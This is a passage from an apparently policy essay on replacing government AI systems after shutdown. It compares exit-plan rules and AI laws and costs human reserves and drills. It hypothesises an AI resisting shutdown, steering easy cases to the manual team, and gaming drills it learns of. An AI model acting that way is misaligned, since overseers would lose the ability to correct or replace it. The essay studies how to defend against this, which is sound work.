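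The supplier also writes two of the most important plans. The public body checks them, but the Cabinet Office's central team only receives confirmation that they exist. A supplier that wanted to be hard to replace could write an exit plan that looked complete but omitted whatever its successor would find difficult. The public body's own contingency plan is safer, as long as its staff did not rely on the supplier or the supplier's AI to write it.

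The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is stricter. Article 28 requires an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must identify alternatives, prepare to move the data and the work, and test the plan sufficiently. The strategy must cover a decline in the quality of the service as well as the supplier's insolvency.

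This comes close to requiring that there be no uncovered gap, but only for financial firms, so a benefits agency would fall outside it. The act also relies on the outgoing supplier, because the contract must provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps working. That suits a customer whose supplier has become too expensive, but if the supplier's AI were driving claimants away, the transition period would prolong the harm.

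### AI laws that provide for stopping

Lawmakers and officials have also written rules specifically for AI. Most of these rules deal with stopping it and leave open who would do its work afterwards.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Must somebody be able to stop the AI? | Must the service continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | No, but developers would have had to consider disruption |
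| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Law since 2025 | No, only a risk management policy | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes | No |
| US guidance for civilian agencies, M-25-21 | Issued in 2025 | Yes, for high-impact uses that break the rules | No, but agencies must stop the AI safely |
| US national security memo, NSPM-11 | Issued in June 2026 | Yes, the government must keep control | No explicit duty in the public text |

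California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully and to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill was an early acknowledgment that switching off an AI can hurt the public, but it did not require anyone to prepare a substitute. The shutdown requirement also covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to a model running on a government's own computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53, which California passed instead in 2025, has no shutdown requirement.

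An earlier version of Montana's law would have required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. The version that passed requires them instead to write a reasonable risk management policy, taking recognised standards into account. An operator could comply without training anyone to take over from the AI.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to let people interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar that halts them in a safe state. The high-risk category includes AI that decides who is eligible for essential public benefits and AI that dispatches ambulances, but probably not most AI used in licensing. Halting ambulance dispatch software could endanger callers even if the software stops as designed. Article 15 lists backup plans only as one way to make a system robust. Article 26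 requires organisations to suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. An agency without a fallback could therefore be legally required to stop an AI it could not replace.

The White House budget office's memo M-25-21 covers AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies must follow minimum practices, such as testing and human oversight, or safely stop using the AI. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would unacceptably impede critical operations. A waiver is easier to justify the more an agency depends on its AI, which weakens the rule for the systems with the most leverage against shutdown.

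The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) addresses the fear behind the quarrel with Anthropic by requiring national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires them to revise their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) attributes "dangerous single-vendor dependencies" to the previous administration's memo.

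Having several suppliers would make it easier to remove any one of them, if engineers connect the other models in advance. It would help less if the models shared a fault, or if the agency could no longer do the work without AI. The ban on outside interference protects the government from an angry supplier, but it also means nobody outside government could quickly stop a misaligned system without permission. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it. The public text does not rule out renewing these exceptions. A classified annex may contain further duties.

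None of these texts would reduce the replacement time for a benefits system by itself.

### What a human reserve would cost

The substitute that depends least on the AI's cooperation is a group of people who can already do the job. Suppose the benefits agency has 40,000 cases to decide each month and wants to be able to handle the most urgent half without AI, while simple software keeps existing payments going. If each caseworker decides 100 cases a month, the agency needs 200 caseworkers.

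It could employ 40 of them full-time to decide a tenth of all cases by hand. The other 160 would have other government jobs and come back for 20 days a year to stay in practice. The prices in the table are invented but plausible for Britain.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 40 full-time caseworkers at £50,000 each, including overheads | £2.0 million |
| 160 reservists for 20 days at £230 a day | £0.7 million |
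| Separate records, simple software, office space and drills | £1.3 million |
| Total | £4.0 million |

If the agency pays a million people an average of £600 a month, the reserve costs about 0.06% of what it pays out.

Suppose that training a full replacement workforce takes three months, during which 120,000 cases arrive. The reserve would decide the 60,000 most urgent, which would otherwise wait with the rest. If delaying each of those cases would do £1,500 of harm, the reserve prevents £90 million of harm. It is worth its £4 million a year if the chance of needing it in any year is above 4.4%. At a chance of 1%, it prevents only £900,000 of expected harm a year.

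But the reserve is useful even if nobody switches off the AI, because the agency can continually compare the AI's decisions with people's. Suppose the full-time team handled a random tenth of the 10,000 monthly claims from people with irregular earnings. At the earlier example's rates, about 50 of the team's 1,000 claimants would give up, compared with 1,800 of the AI's 9,000. The agency would see the difference within months. If it would otherwise have taken a year longer to notice, the comparison would prevent about 16,000 people from giving up.

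Emergency dispatch needs a different kind of reserve because it can't leave half the calls unanswered. If calls came in at the rate of the Optus outage, 43 an hour, and each lasted ten minutes, about seven would be in progress on average. Allowing for busy periods, the service might need 12 dispatchers on duty. Staffing each post day and night takes about five people, so the reserve would need 60 people and cost £3 million a year. Those on shift would have to be in the control room already, because arriving the next morning would be too late. The service could keep the reservists in practice by giving them a share of the real calls.

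A reserve would hold up well against an AI that resisted shutdown, but only if the AI had no control over it. Someone other than the AI would have to choose the cases for the team that works by hand, or the AI could send it only easy ones. The staff would need their own copy of the records and a way to log in that didn't depend on the AI. The government would also have to avoid counting on the same people to cover two agencies at once. If the 160 reservists normally worked for the tax authority, and overseers shut down the AI at both agencies, the reservists could staff only one.

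### Why reserves get cut, and what drills are for

At a 1% chance of needing the reserve, a finance ministry that considered only shutdowns would correctly calculate that the reserve costs more than it saves, and would cut it. That calculation would omit the value of the comparison with the AI, and perhaps the chance of needing the reserve for a cyberattack or a fire. The agency also pays for the reserve every year, while claimants would suffer most of the harm if it were missing.

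Bank regulators deal with a similar temptation by requiring large banks to keep a minimum amount of debt that the authorities can turn into shares, even after ten quiet years. Switzerland plans to go further and let its regulator, FINMA, impose capital surcharges on banks that prepare badly for a crisis, according to the Financial Stability Board. A legislature could similarly require an agency to decide at least a tenth of its cases by hand, and forbid it to give its AI any new function until the reserve had passed a drill. A later legislature could repeal the rule, but it would have to do so openly.

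Without drills, nobody knows whether the people on the list can do the work. Bank regulators have reached the same view about plans for handling bank failures. The EU's Single Resolution Board shifted its focus to testing in 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *SRB resolvability assessment of banking union banks in 2025* (2026), and Brazil now requires simulation tests.

An agency could take the AI out of one of its ten regions for a day and time how long the reserve took to reach half the normal volume. That region would handle about 200 cases a day, so roughly 100 people would wait a little longer. Suppose the plan assumed the reserve would be ready in two days, but the drill suggested nine. With a tolerance time of three days, the agency would have a six-day gap that its plan did not account for.

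The date of a drill should be kept secret from both the AI and the staff. An AI that knew about the drill could tidy only the records of the region being tested. The reserve team should not be allowed to ask the AI for help during the drill, since it could not do so after a real shutdown. Longer drills would reveal more, because a team can sometimes get through one day by working late and postponing the hard cases.

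Gruetzemacher suggests that this kind of resilience may also deter an AI planning to undermine human control, because the AI would be less certain of succeeding. Nobody has tested this, and it could work only on an AI that knew about the preparations and took them into account. The same drills could show such an AI where the reserve was weakest, so the agency should keep the detailed results on computers the AI cannot read.
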